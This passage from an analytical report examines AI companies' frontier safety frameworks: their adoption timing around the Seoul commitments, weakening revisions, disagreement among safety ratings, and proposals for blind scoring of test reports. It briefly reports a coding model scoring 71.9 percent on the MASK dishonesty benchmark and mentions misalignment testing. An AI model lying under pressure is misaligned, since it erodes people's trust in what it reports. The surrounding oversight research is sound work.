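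Zhu considers two explanations for why some changes go unrecorded. One is structural secrecy, in which specialised staff each see only part of what their organisation is doing, so some changes are missed by accident. The other is decoupling, in which an organisation displays its policy for the sake of appearances. He argues that accidental omissions wouldn't affect weakenings more often than improvements, while an organisation concerned with appearances would have a reason to hide weakenings more often.

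That supports decoupling only modestly, because Zhu compared policies with other documents and not with what the companies tested. The weakenings could also count against decoupling. A company that ignored its framework would have little reason to rewrite it, so the revisions suggest that some commitments had begun to constrain the companies, or that the companies expected someone to enforce them. California's penalties can't be the whole explanation, because the share of weakenings was 78 percent in revisions before the law took effect in January 2026 and 72 percent afterwards.

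Policy and practice can also diverge while a company follows every procedure. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It argues that commercial pressure and a run of uneventful releases gradually change what an organisation accepts as safe. Unlike a decoupled developer, which would skip tests it had promised, a drifting developer would run them and tolerate worse results.

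One of Zhu's examples resembles drift. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. The next version dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", which gives the company more room to decide that a model hasn't reached the threshold. Barkett and colleagues argue by analogy from disasters that they chose because investigators had documented them well, so their cases can't show how common such drift is. To distinguish drift from decoupling, researchers would need records of which tests a developer ran and what it did with the results.

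### When isomorphism is a true rival

Isomorphism competes with the safety community as an explanation only if the pressure would have existed, and would have led to much the same frameworks, without the community. The answer also depends on whether the question is about a developer's own ties or the community's total effect:

| Why a developer adopted a framework | Rival to the effect of its ties? | Rival to the community's total effect? |
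|---|---|---|
| A law that exists because of the community | Yes | No |
| A law or customer's demand that would have existed anyway | Yes | Yes |
| Imitation of a framework based on METR's proposal | Yes | No |
| Standards that its safety researchers brought from the community | No | No |
| Standards that its security engineers or lawyers brought from their own professions | Yes | Yes |

Imitation causes the most confusion. If a developer with no ties to the safety community copies Anthropic's safety framework, that is good evidence that a company can adopt one without such ties. But the copying is a spillover from the community. It would count against the community's total effect only if, without the community, someone else would have written a similar framework for the developer to copy.

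Normative pressure is a rival explanation to the safety community's influence only when it comes from a different profession. A safety researcher who joins a developer and insists on uplift trials exerts normative pressure in DiMaggio and Powell's sense, but this is also the influence that comparing strongly and weakly tied developers is meant to measure. Even if professional norms explain a developer's framework, we can't tell whether the safety community influenced it until we know which profession the norms came from.

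A framework's content gives some indication of whether the safety community influenced it. Cohere's includes only four of METR's nine elements: weight security, deployment measures, accountability and updates. An ordinary corporate security department might well have produced those four without any contact with the safety community. Such a department seems less likely to have thought of halting development or drawing out a model's hidden capabilities.

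The risks that frameworks cover support the same conclusion. Eleven of the twelve mention biological or similar weapons and at least ten mention hacking, both of which governments and security professionals already worried about. Only six cover the automation of AI research, a concern much more specific to the safety community. Three of those six are from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the others are from Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. But a framework that leaves out this risk may still owe a lot to the community. G42's initial list covers only biological threats and hacking, despite SaferAI's help.

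## What the order and dates of adoption show

Publication dates can help to separate law, imitation and the safety community's influence, because each should lead developers to publish at different times.

### When each developer published

Zhu dated every public version of the twelve frameworks, turning first to developers' own pages and last to Internet Archive captures. Meta's and xAI's documents confirm the dates of those two companies' first versions. METR listed the same twelve developers in March 2025.

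| Developer | First framework | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | October 2024; March and May 2025; February, April (two), May and July 2026 |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | February and September 2025; April 2026 |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | July 2026 |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | None |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | April 2026 |
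| G42 | 6 February 2025 | None |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | None |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | February, August and December 2025; June 2026 |
| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | None |
| NVIDIA | 17 February 2025 | None |

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024 had until the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025 to publish a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, according to the dates Zhu gives, although he describes all twelve frameworks as following it. Seven more of the original signatories met the deadline, if xAI's draft counts.

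When METR last listed the signatories, in December 2025, six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Z.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhu still counted twelve developers with frameworks in September 2026.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction about timing |
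|---|---|
| Community influence | A developer publishes soon after it forms new ties |
| Imitation | A developer publishes after its rivals do |
| Deadlines | Developers publish just before fixed dates |
| Capability | A developer publishes when its models become stronger |

Researchers who study the timing of events often use a hazard model. The hazard here is the chance that a developer without a framework publishes one in a given month. A simple version is

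h = h₀ × exp(aT + bR + cD + dK)

where

- T is the number of ties the developer formed in the past year
- R is the number of rivals that have already published
- D is 1 in the month of a deadline that applies to the developer, and 0 otherwise
- K is the capability of the developer's best model
- h₀ is the chance of publishing when all four are zero

Each coefficient measures how strongly the factor behind one explanation affects timing. If a is 0.7, for example, each new tie roughly doubles the chance of publishing that month, because exp(0.7) is about 2. If a is zero, new ties make no difference.

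The public dates allow a rough estimate of the deadline's effect. Between the Seoul summit and the end of January 2025, the twenty eventual signatories spent a combined total of about 128 months without a framework, and two of them, Naver and Magic, published one. The chance that a company would publish in a given month was therefore about 1.6 percent. In February 2025, the month of the deadline, seven of the remaining fifteen companies published, or 47 percent, about 30 times the earlier monthly rate.

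From March 2025 to August 2026, none of the eight remaining signatories published a framework, although they had twelve to copy and access to much better models. If imitation or capability drove adoption, it should have sped up. But this is only modest evidence against those explanations, because even at the earlier rate of 1.6 percent per company per month, there was about a 10 percent chance that none of the eight would publish in eighteen months. The eight may also have been the least willing signatories from the start.

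The other coefficients are harder to estimate because twelve publications are too few to separate four effects, and most ties have no reliable date. The order of publication helps somewhat. The three strongly tied developers were the first of the twelve to publish, which would have a 1 in 220 chance of happening if the order were random. Community influence could explain this, but so could capability, since these three also had some of the most capable models.

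Capability is a poor explanation for the order of the later adoptions. Naver and Magic, both well behind the frontier, published at least seven months before Meta and Microsoft. New ties don't explain xAI's date either, since its adviser from the safety community had joined well over a year before it published.

Ties might still affect whether a company keeps its promise. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both from the United Arab Emirates, signed at Seoul. G42, which had help from SaferAI, published a safety framework, but the institute did not publish one. This is only one pair, though, and G42 may have sought help because it had already decided to publish.

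### The February 2025 cluster

Nine developers published their first framework after Seoul, seven of them in February 2025. Suppose each had been equally likely to publish on any day from 22 May 2024 to 28 February 2025. February contains 28 of those 283 days, so each developer would have had a 9.9 percent chance of publishing in that month. The probability that at least seven of the nine would do so is

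36 × 0.099⁷ × 0.901² + 9 × 0.099⁸ × 0.901 + 0.099⁹ ≈ 0.0000028

or about 1 in 360,000. The three terms cover exactly seven, eight and nine developers, and 36 is the number of ways to choose seven from nine. Ending the period in February favours the even-spread hypothesis, because none of the other signatories published over the next year and a half. Leaving out xAI, on the grounds that a draft isn't a framework, raises the probability to about 1 in 45,000.

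The calculation also assumes that the companies decided independently. If they talked to one another, the seven publications might represent only three separate decisions. The probability that at least three of five decisions would fall in February is still low, at about 0.8 percent.

Imitation can also produce clusters, but it probably doesn't explain this one. Five other companies published within eight days of Meta, and a large company would struggle to write and approve a framework that quickly. Google DeepMind, which already had a framework and so had no need to copy one, also published a revision on 4 February.

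When Meta published its framework, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that several more would follow within a week as companies tried to appear to meet the Seoul commitments before the Paris summit. This prediction is better evidence that the deadline prompted the cluster than a pattern noticed afterwards would be.

Meta gave the same reason for its own framework. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) announced the framework as "in line with the commitment we made at last year's global AI Seoul Summit", and the framework's opening lines repeat the point. *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, concludes that Meta hadn't published entirely at its own discretion. A company has an interest in appearing to keep its promises, so Meta's statement doesn't prove that it would have published nothing without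 the commitment. However, the statement does make it hard to argue that the date was a coincidence.

The cluster therefore shows that the companies responded to a shared trigger, but not who created it. The companies would have published on the same days, and D in the hazard model would have the same values, whether or not British officials took the idea of a safety framework from METR.

### Revisions before the legal deadlines

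Revisions are much less bunched. Three legal dates matter most: 2 August 2025, when the EU's duties began to apply; 1 January 2026, when California's law took effect; and 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. Only three of the 19 later versions in the table came out in the 30 days before one of these dates. They were xAI's in December 2025 and Naver's and Anthropic's in July 2026. A fourth, from xAI, fell three days outside the last window.

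If developers had spread their revisions evenly from September 2023 to early September 2026, an average of about 1.6 would have fallen in those windows, and the chance of three or more would have been about one in five. So these dates provide little evidence that legal deadlines determined when companies revised their frameworks.

But counting only companies' main frameworks may miss part of their response to the law. On 19 December 2025, thirteen days before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* as much thinner than Anthropic's main policy and designed specifically to satisfy the new law. Anthropic left its main policy unchanged until February, so an analyst who looked only at that policy would find no response to the January deadline.

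### Anticipation and mistaken sequences

Comparing the periods before and after an event assumes that nobody acted in expectation of it. That assumption may fail for Google DeepMind, which published its first framework four days before the governments announced the Seoul commitments. Google was among the original signatories, so it must have known about the commitments in advance. If the coming summit prompted the framework, a before-and-after comparison would wrongly treat it as something that would have happened without the summit.

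Magic may have written its policy without having promised one, although the timing suggests that the policy resulted from the Seoul summit. Magic published it six weeks after the summit but was not an original signatory, and the UK government didn't add later signatories to its list until 7 February 2025.

NVIDIA also joined after the summit, and it published ten days after the government updated the list. Ten days is a short time to write and approve such a document, so NVIDIA had probably started work before its name appeared, and signing may have been one step in an existing plan. A new tie can also be part of such a plan, in which case the hazard model would wrongly attribute the publication to the tie.

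### Publishing a policy and starting to test

The date of a framework is also a poor guide to when a developer began testing. Meta's July 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reports uplift studies for hacking and for chemical and biological weapons, so Meta had run such tests at least six months before it published a framework. METR's March 2025 survey cites the paper in listing Meta among the organisations that had already assessed biological risks from AI. Meta's framework also refers to CyberSecEval, a set of hacking tests that the company had already developed and released.

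If the outcome being studied is testing, using 3 February 2025 as Meta's starting date would wrongly attribute Meta's earlier testing to the Paris deadline. Meta ran its first uplift studies by July 2024 at the latest, and it may have run them earlier, because a company can test for months before it reports anything.

Other developers published policies before fully putting them into practice. Magic promised in its July 2024 policy to develop detailed dangerous capability evaluations before deploying frontier coding models, so at least some of its tests didn't exist yet. xAI limited its February 2025 draft to future models "not currently in development", so it didn't cover Grok 3, which xAI released a week later.

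An analyst should record the dates of each developer's first framework and first documented dangerous capability evaluation. The Seoul deadline clearly affected when several companies adopted their first frameworks, but its effect on the evaluation dates is much less certain.

### What changed after the deadline

A company can meet a deadline and later change the text it published. Meta's original framework, like the Seoul commitments, covered future models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. According to Zhu, Meta had replaced the file by 28 March 2025 without changing its version number. The new text covered only models that exceed the most advanced ones, which could exempt a model that only matches its strongest rival.

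xAI's framework changed more. In xAI's draft of 10 February 2025, the company proposed eleven numerical limits, each with a placeholder such as "X%" and an example value. Six limits concerned benchmarks of biological and hacking knowledge or skill. The other five concerned honesty and the values that a model appears to hold. xAI wrote that its safeguards would be adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the limits.

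Some of the example limits were demanding. xAI suggested a limit of 15 percent on a test of practical virology, although the best models had already reached 35.4 percent. xAI gave existing models' scores for four of the six knowledge and skill benchmarks, and all four example limits were below those scores. To meet limits like these, xAI would have had to make Grok refuse many questions or remove some of its knowledge.

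The company promised an updated version within three months. It missed that deadline, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported, and published the final text on 20 August:

| Date | Nearby event | Numerical limits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | First day of the Paris summit | Eleven, all placeholders |
| 20 August 2025 | EU duties had applied for 18 days | Two |
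| 30 December 2025 | Two days before California's law took effect | Honesty limit kept |
| 30 June 2026 | 33 days before EU enforcement | None |

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 still listed most of the biology and hacking benchmarks but no longer set limits for them. One of the two remaining limits required Grok to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which measures refusals rather than capability. The other required a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

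A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, called these limits nearly meaningless because meeting them is little evidence that a model is safe. A week after publishing the limits, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent on MASK, according to Gallagher. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model, but its framework contained no such exception.

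The August text was weaker than the draft in some respects and stronger in others. It applied to xAI's current models, and it identified five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon for which filters would block help. xAI identified those steps with SecureBio, RAND (a research organisation) and others. Zhu counted 17 commitments that xAI weakened or removed in this revision, 10 that it strengthened and 7 that it added.

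Later versions followed the law more closely. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of December 2025 adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. The June 2026 version took its risk categories from the EU's Code of Practice and widened xAI's testing commitments, promising a full risk assessment at least once a year and state-of-the-art evaluations, with uplift studies as one possible method. It also replaced the last numerical limits with a general promise to keep risks acceptable, with a margin for safety, so outsiders could no longer use those limits to check whether a model had failed.

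## Safety ratings as a measure of thoroughness

Several calculations so far have used the Future of Life Institute's risk assessment grades as a proxy for thoroughness. The grades are convenient because they are public and cover nine developers. But each grade is a judgement about what a company has disclosed, and other raters rank the same companies differently.

### How the raters arrive at a score

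In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI’s researchers rated twelve safety frameworks based only on the documents themselves. They scored each one on 65 weighted criteria, grouped into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (for example with safeguards and security) and governing the process. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50 percent for decent detail with important gaps, and 100 percent only for an exemplary treatment. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

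The Future of Life Institute rates AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For the summer 2026 edition, staff gathered evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, partly from public sources and partly from a survey. Seven outside reviewers gave letter grades for the areas they knew about, weighing the indicators within each area as they saw fit. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averages the reviewers' grades within each area, and then averages the six area scores. Only the risk assessment area is mainly about testing. The others cover subjects such as watermarking, military contracts and whistleblower protection, so eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reasonably treats the overall score as a measure of corporate governance more than of product safety.

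AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Stein-Perlman (2025), rated seven companies on matters such as planning for dangerous capabilities and sharing information about risks. Its last update was in September 2025, so the ratings are no longer current.

| Developer | SaferAI score | Index score, summer 2025 | Index score, summer 2026 | Index risk assessment grade, 2025 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ → C+ |
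| OpenAI | 33% | 2.10 | 2.28 | C → C+ |
| G42 | 24% | – | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | 1.06 | 1.32 | D → D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 1.76 | 2.01 | C− → C+ |
| Microsoft | 18% | – | – | – |
| Amazon | 18% | – | – | – |
| xAI | 16% | 1.23 | 0.65 | F → D− |
| NVIDIA | 16% | – | – | – |
| Magic | 11% | – | – | – |
| Naver | 10% | – | – | – |
| Cohere | 8% | – | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | 0.62 | 0.88 | F → F |
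| Alibaba | – | – | 0.87 | F (2026 only) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 0.47 | F → F |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | F (2026 only) |

The median SaferAI score is 18 percent. SaferAI deliberately set an ambitious standard, so a low percentage doesn't mean that a framework is poor compared with other frameworks. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so these scores are not its latest.

### How the choice of rating changes the answer

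Google DeepMind has strong ties to the safety community and Meta has weaker ones, so comparing their ratings is a small test of whether ties matter. AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind well ahead, at 20 percent to Meta's 5 percent, but SaferAI puts Meta ahead by one point, 21 to 20. AI Lab Watch's scores could therefore be cited as evidence that ties matter, and SaferAI's as a reason to doubt it.

SaferAI attributes the difference to what each rating covers. In its framework, Meta commits more clearly to modeling how harm could occur and to monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind more often uses wording that leaves it free to decide later. AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute also look at model cards (the documents in which developers report test results) and published research, where Google DeepMind does better.

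The order can change within a single rating too. In July 2025, Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind the highest score for planning, 26 percent, but only 13 percent for sharing information about risks, compared with xAI's 28 percent. Leaving out SaferAI's governance dimension puts Meta and Google DeepMind in a tie at 23.3 percent and moves OpenAI ahead of Anthropic.

xAI shows why an overall score is a poor substitute for a measure of testing. Its score in the index almost halved between summer 2025 and summer 2026, from 1.23 to 0.65. Over the same period its risk assessment grade rose from an F to a D−. An analyst who used the overall scores would conclude that xAI's testing had got worse, when the reviewers thought it had improved slightly.

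SaferAI and the 2026 index have five developers in common and rank them in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind change places. Spearman's rank correlation measures this agreement on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). If d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies, it is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × 24) = 0.9

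Even a correlation this high proves very little with only five companies. Five of the 120 possible orders would agree at least this well, so the match could be chance. Much of the agreement also comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which lead both lists. Among the other three companies, the correlation is only 0.5.

The ratings also cover policies from different times. SaferAI scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, whereas the Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw the 2026 version, which had dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The two ratings are not independent either. For its section on safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, and the institute's own panel did only the grading. Even so, the panel gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C−, whereas SaferAI ranked Meta's higher.

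Investors have had a similar problem with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared the ratings of six agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* and found an average correlation of 0.54. They attributed 56 percent of the divergence to measurement (agencies judged the same attribute differently), 38 percent to scope (they looked at different attributes) and 6 percent to weights (they gave attributes different importance).

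The ratings of Meta and Google DeepMind seem to differ mostly because they cover different things. But the ESG result suggests that raters who agreed to look only at testing would still disagree about how good it was. Two ratings that share indicators and evidence tend to hide such disagreement, so a third rater who collected evidence separately would provide a better check than the 0.9 figure.

### Raters who belong to the community

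SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and several of the institute's reviewers belong to the safety community. Stuart Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and David Krueger initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Robert Trager, who joined the panel for the 2026 edition, works partly at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that prominent panel members share its concerns.

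Strong concern about AI could make a reviewer harsh, but that would bias the comparison only if the reviewer treated strongly and weakly tied developers differently. If a reviewer takes a full grade off every company, the gap between the two groups stays the same.

The ratings show little sign of plain favouritism. No company earned an overall grade above C+ in 2026, and *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that few grades in the previous edition were above a C. One reviewer in 2026 blamed Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, for undermining safety frameworks across the industry when it retreated from its promise to pause.

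Shared standards are a more serious worry. Developers with ties to the safety community have had more chances to learn which tests it values and how it likes them described. A company that tests carefully in some other way may get less credit. One reviewer on the panel made a related complaint, that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't discuss how they choose which risks to test for.

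Companies also earn credit on some indicators for engaging with the safety community. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another records whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, which the institute organised. A third covers support for outside safety research, such as mentoring and grants.

For a rough estimate of these three indicators' effect, suppose reviewers weighted all the indicators in an area equally. The survey and the statement are two of ten indicators in an area that supplies a sixth of the overall score, so raising either from an F to an A would add 4.0/60 = 0.07 points. Support for outside research is one of four indicators in an area with the same weight, so the same change there would add 4.0/24 = 0.17 points. Together the three could add about 0.3 points. The strongly tied developers score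 1.56 points higher overall on average than the weakly tied ones, so these indicators could explain at most about a fifth of the gap.

The true share is probably smaller, because the superintelligence indicator favours a weakly tied company. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement, while no corporate leader at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind did. None of the three indicators belongs to the risk assessment area, which is another reason to prefer that area's grades. However, that area includes outside testing, and a contract with an evaluator is also a tie to the safety community.

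Reviewers also know whose work they are grading. A Future of Life Institute grading sheet from winter 2025 lists the evidence in columns under the companies' names, as do the 2026 sheets. Berg and colleagues found that an ESG agency's overall opinion of a firm tends to affect its scores on specific issues. A reviewer who thinks well of Anthropic might likewise read a vague passage in its model card generously.

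The summary of the institute's 2026 report lists only OpenAI as having disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use of the model, though the report's evidence sheet also has an entry for Meta. Meta's outside tests finished before broad internal use, while OpenAI's finished afterwards. This small error does not prove bias, but it leaves out a point in favor of a developer with weak ties to the safety community, and blind grading would guard against errors of this kind.

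### The raters' safeguards and replies

Both raters have tried to limit these problems. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest and searched for evidence in the same way for every company. It asks reviewers to grade against absolute standards and averages their grades, so no single reviewer decides a result. It also gives reviewers background on Chinese regulation so they don't judge Chinese companies by American habits of disclosure.

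At SaferAI, two researchers assigned the scores and two others checked them all for consistency. SaferAI also publishes the quotations and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores, which is a stronger safeguard than any claim to impartiality because a sceptic can rescore the same passages. The institute publishes its evidence but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, which protects reviewers from pressure but prevents outsiders from seeing how much the reviewers disagreed.

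Mistral, which came last in the 2026 index, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models. The company leaves customers to build in the safety controls they need. Its objection is fair for some indicators, such as the one on preventing users from removing safeguards by retraining a model, but it is a weak defence of Mistral's F for risk assessment. A company that releases weights can still test the model first and publish the results, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

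SaferAI discloses that it helped with G42's framework, which it ranked third of twelve. This is its most obvious conflict of interest, but removing G42 leaves the median at 18 percent and doesn't change the order of the other companies, so the conflict matters mainly for conclusions about G42.

G42 ranked third because of its governance score, which was 38 percent against a median of 20. For example, it scored 90 percent for having a management committee on risk, while nine of the other eleven companies scored zero. Without the governance dimension, G42 would score 19.7 percent and fall to fifth. It could have scored well on governance without favouritism, because SaferAI's founder was the lead author of the paper from which the criteria come, and a company that took SaferAI's advice would naturally write a framework that meets them. G42's score would then be good evidence that the community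 influenced its framework, but poor evidence of how G42 tests.

### Missing answers and unkept promises

xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, four of the nine companies in the 2026 index, didn't answer the survey. All three strongly tied developers answered, but only two of the six weakly tied ones did, so the survey mostly adds to the records of the strongly tied developers. For instance, OpenAI told the institute that an outside evaluator had continuous access to a model for two to three weeks before release, while reviewers had no such information about Mistral.

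A company's answers can reflect badly on it. Z.ai replied that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, so its F is based partly on a known lack of testing. Mistral also got an F, but because information was missing, and the two grades look identical in a dataset.

SaferAI avoids the problem of missing survey answers by rating only published frameworks, but it therefore scores what companies promise rather than whether they keep those promises. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI mentions this lapse as a limitation of its method, which cannot deduct points for it.

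SaferAI rated xAI above Google DeepMind for its commitment to tell the public about its risk assessments, but Google DeepMind disclosed more in practice. xAI scored 75 percent and Google DeepMind 25 percent, because Google DeepMind's framework doesn't commit it to publishing the assessments. Google DeepMind nevertheless published a separate report assessing Gemini 3 Pro against its framework, with results on hacking, weapons, manipulation, AI research and misalignment. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 contains nothing on AI research.

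SaferAI rates companies on their frameworks because counting every document would favour large companies, which publish more, and because a research paper may describe an experiment that the company never repeated. It also argues that a company ought to state its practices in public, so a thin framework is a fault even if the work behind it is good. These are good reasons for rating frameworks this way, but the scores still don't measure testing. SaferAI warns that a company could satisfy a criterion with a badly designed process, such as a threshold set too high to catch anything.

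### Ratings as a cause of change

A rating can also change what it measures. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred companies that an agency rated on their environmental record. The agency had expanded its coverage for its own reasons, which gave the researchers something close to a natural experiment. Companies with poor ratings later improved their performance more than other companies, especially where improvement was cheap or regulation was strict.

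If AI developers respond in the same way, safety ratings are another source of spillover to companies with no ties to the community. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey is already affecting companies' internal discussions, and cited the growing number that take part. But he has an obvious interest in believing this, and answering a survey takes much less effort than running a laboratory trial.

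The scores show no clear sign that weakly tied developers are catching up with strongly tied ones. The Future of Life Institute rated seven companies in summer 2025 and again a year later. On average, the three strongly tied developers gained 0.15 points and the four weakly tied ones gained 0.01. Without xAI, whose score fell, the weakly tied developers gained an average of 0.21. The 2026 index had two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so some of these changes may be unrelated to how the companies responded.

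Chatterji and Toffel compared newly rated companies with companies that the agency didn't rate. An analyst could try the same with AI developers, since Alibaba joined the index in its winter 2025 edition and Mistral joined in summer 2026. But the institute picks companies largely for the capability of their models, and developers with more capable models have reason to test more anyway. Two companies are also far too few for this comparison. Internal documents that mention a grade would be better evidence that the grade changed something.

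### Scoring test reports blind

A better measure of thoroughness would leave out promises, statements and governance, and score what developers report about their tests without revealing who ran them. It could work as follows:

1. Choose one model per developer and collect everything the developer had published about testing it by the day of release.
2. Ask one person to copy the facts onto a standard form, leaving out the names of the company and the model and replacing house terms such as Google DeepMind's "critical capability level".
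3. Ask several other people to score each form separately. Some should come from outside the safety community, for instance from clinical trials or aviation safety.
4. Fix the scoring rules and weights in advance, and publish every scorer's marks.

For each area of risk, the form should cover elicitation, human uplift trials and outside access. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full abilities. Testing only the released version would earn the fewest points, and retraining the model to imitate a well-funded attacker, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, would earn the most. For human uplift, a controlled trial of practical work would earn more points than written questions. The section on outside access should record how long evaluators had to test the model, whether they could use a version that doesn't refuse, and whether they could publish without the company's approval.

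The Future of Life Institute's evidence for 2026 is detailed enough for a crude trial run, though not a blind one:

| Reported for the model in the index | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing time or repeated attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Tools to help the model in tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Tests of a version that refuses less | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
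| Outsiders tested before release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Outsiders had a version with fewer refusals or filters | Not reported | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Outside tests finished before broad internal use | Not reported | No | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |
| **Total "yes"** | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have no "yes" in any row. The table omits human uplift trials because the institute found none on the nine models, although Anthropic had run two on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

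Meta ranks first, although the institute's reviewers gave it a D+ for risk assessment and gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each. The reviewers may well be right, since Meta omitted tests of manipulation and a yes-or-no list doesn't show how demanding each test was. But we would also expect a lower grade for Meta if its reputation had influenced the reviewers, and only blind scoring could distinguish the two explanations.

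A total that includes entries marked "not reported" is best treated as a range, so that an analyst doesn't count silence as proof of carelessness. Anthropic's total could be from 4 to 6, and xAI's from 1 to 6. DeepSeek's could in principle be from 0 to 6, though a developer that had done all of this would have had good reason to mention it. Z.ai's can't exceed 3, because the company told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing.

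Scorers would need clear rules for borderline cases. For example, Google DeepMind ran a controlled study of whether Gemini models could change people's beliefs more than non-AI material could. The institute lists the study under manipulation and records no uplift trial for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but someone could reasonably count the study as an uplift trial.

The form could build on an existing reporting standard. *STREAM* (McCaslin et al., 2025), which drew on consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, sets out what a model report should disclose about its tests and includes a three-page template. The standard initially covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, so hacking, loss of control and uplift trials would need their own forms. It also measures only whether a report gives enough detail to judge a test. Scorers should therefore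 mark the quality of reporting and testing separately, since a company can describe a weak test in full detail.

Removing names may not hide a company's identity, because specialists will recognise some developers by their favourite benchmarks. After marking each form, scorers should therefore guess which company it describes. If they often guess correctly, and they give the forms they attribute to Anthropic higher marks than other scorers give the same forms, their opinion of the company is probably still affecting the result.

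## Comparisons across developers and within one developer

Until someone scores test reports blind, analysts have to work with the few existing ratings. These are enough to check whether the gap between strongly and weakly tied developers could be due to chance, and whether it remains when the comparison companies are chosen more fairly. Analysts can also check whether the gap appears where ties shouldn't matter, and whether one developer's testing changed when its ties did.

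### A permutation test on SaferAI's scores

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Anthropic 34 percent, OpenAI 33 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, an average of 29. The other nine companies average 15.8, which is 13.2 points lower.

A permutation test measures how unusual such a gap is. Suppose ties have no bearing on the scores, so that the label "strongly tied" could just as well belong to any three of the twelve companies. The number of possible groups of three is

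(12 × 11 × 10) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 220

The analyst calculates the average score of every group and counts how many reach 29 percent. A group does so only if it contains Anthropic, OpenAI and a third developer that scores at least 20 percent, which can be G42, Meta or Google DeepMind. Three of the 220 groups therefore score at least as high as the real one. This share, 1.4 percent, is the p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this strong if the labels were assigned at random.

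The result depends on who counts as strongly tied. G42 had SaferAI's help with its framework, and xAI has an adviser from the safety community, so an analyst could defend moving either or both:

| Strongly tied group | Its average | Average of the rest | Gap | Groups of the same size that score as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 29.0 | 15.8 | 13.2 | 3 of 220 (1.4%) |
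| The same three and G42 | 27.8 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 2 of 495 (0.4%) |
| The same three and xAI | 25.8 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 16 of 495 (3.2%) |
| The same three, G42 and xAI | 25.4 | 14.6 | 10.8 | 10 of 792 (1.3%) |

Moving both companies cuts the gap by 2.4 points but hardly changes the p-value, because the average of five scores varies less between random groups than the average of three. The row with G42 alone has the smallest p-value but is the least reliable, since SaferAI both helped with G42's framework and scored it.

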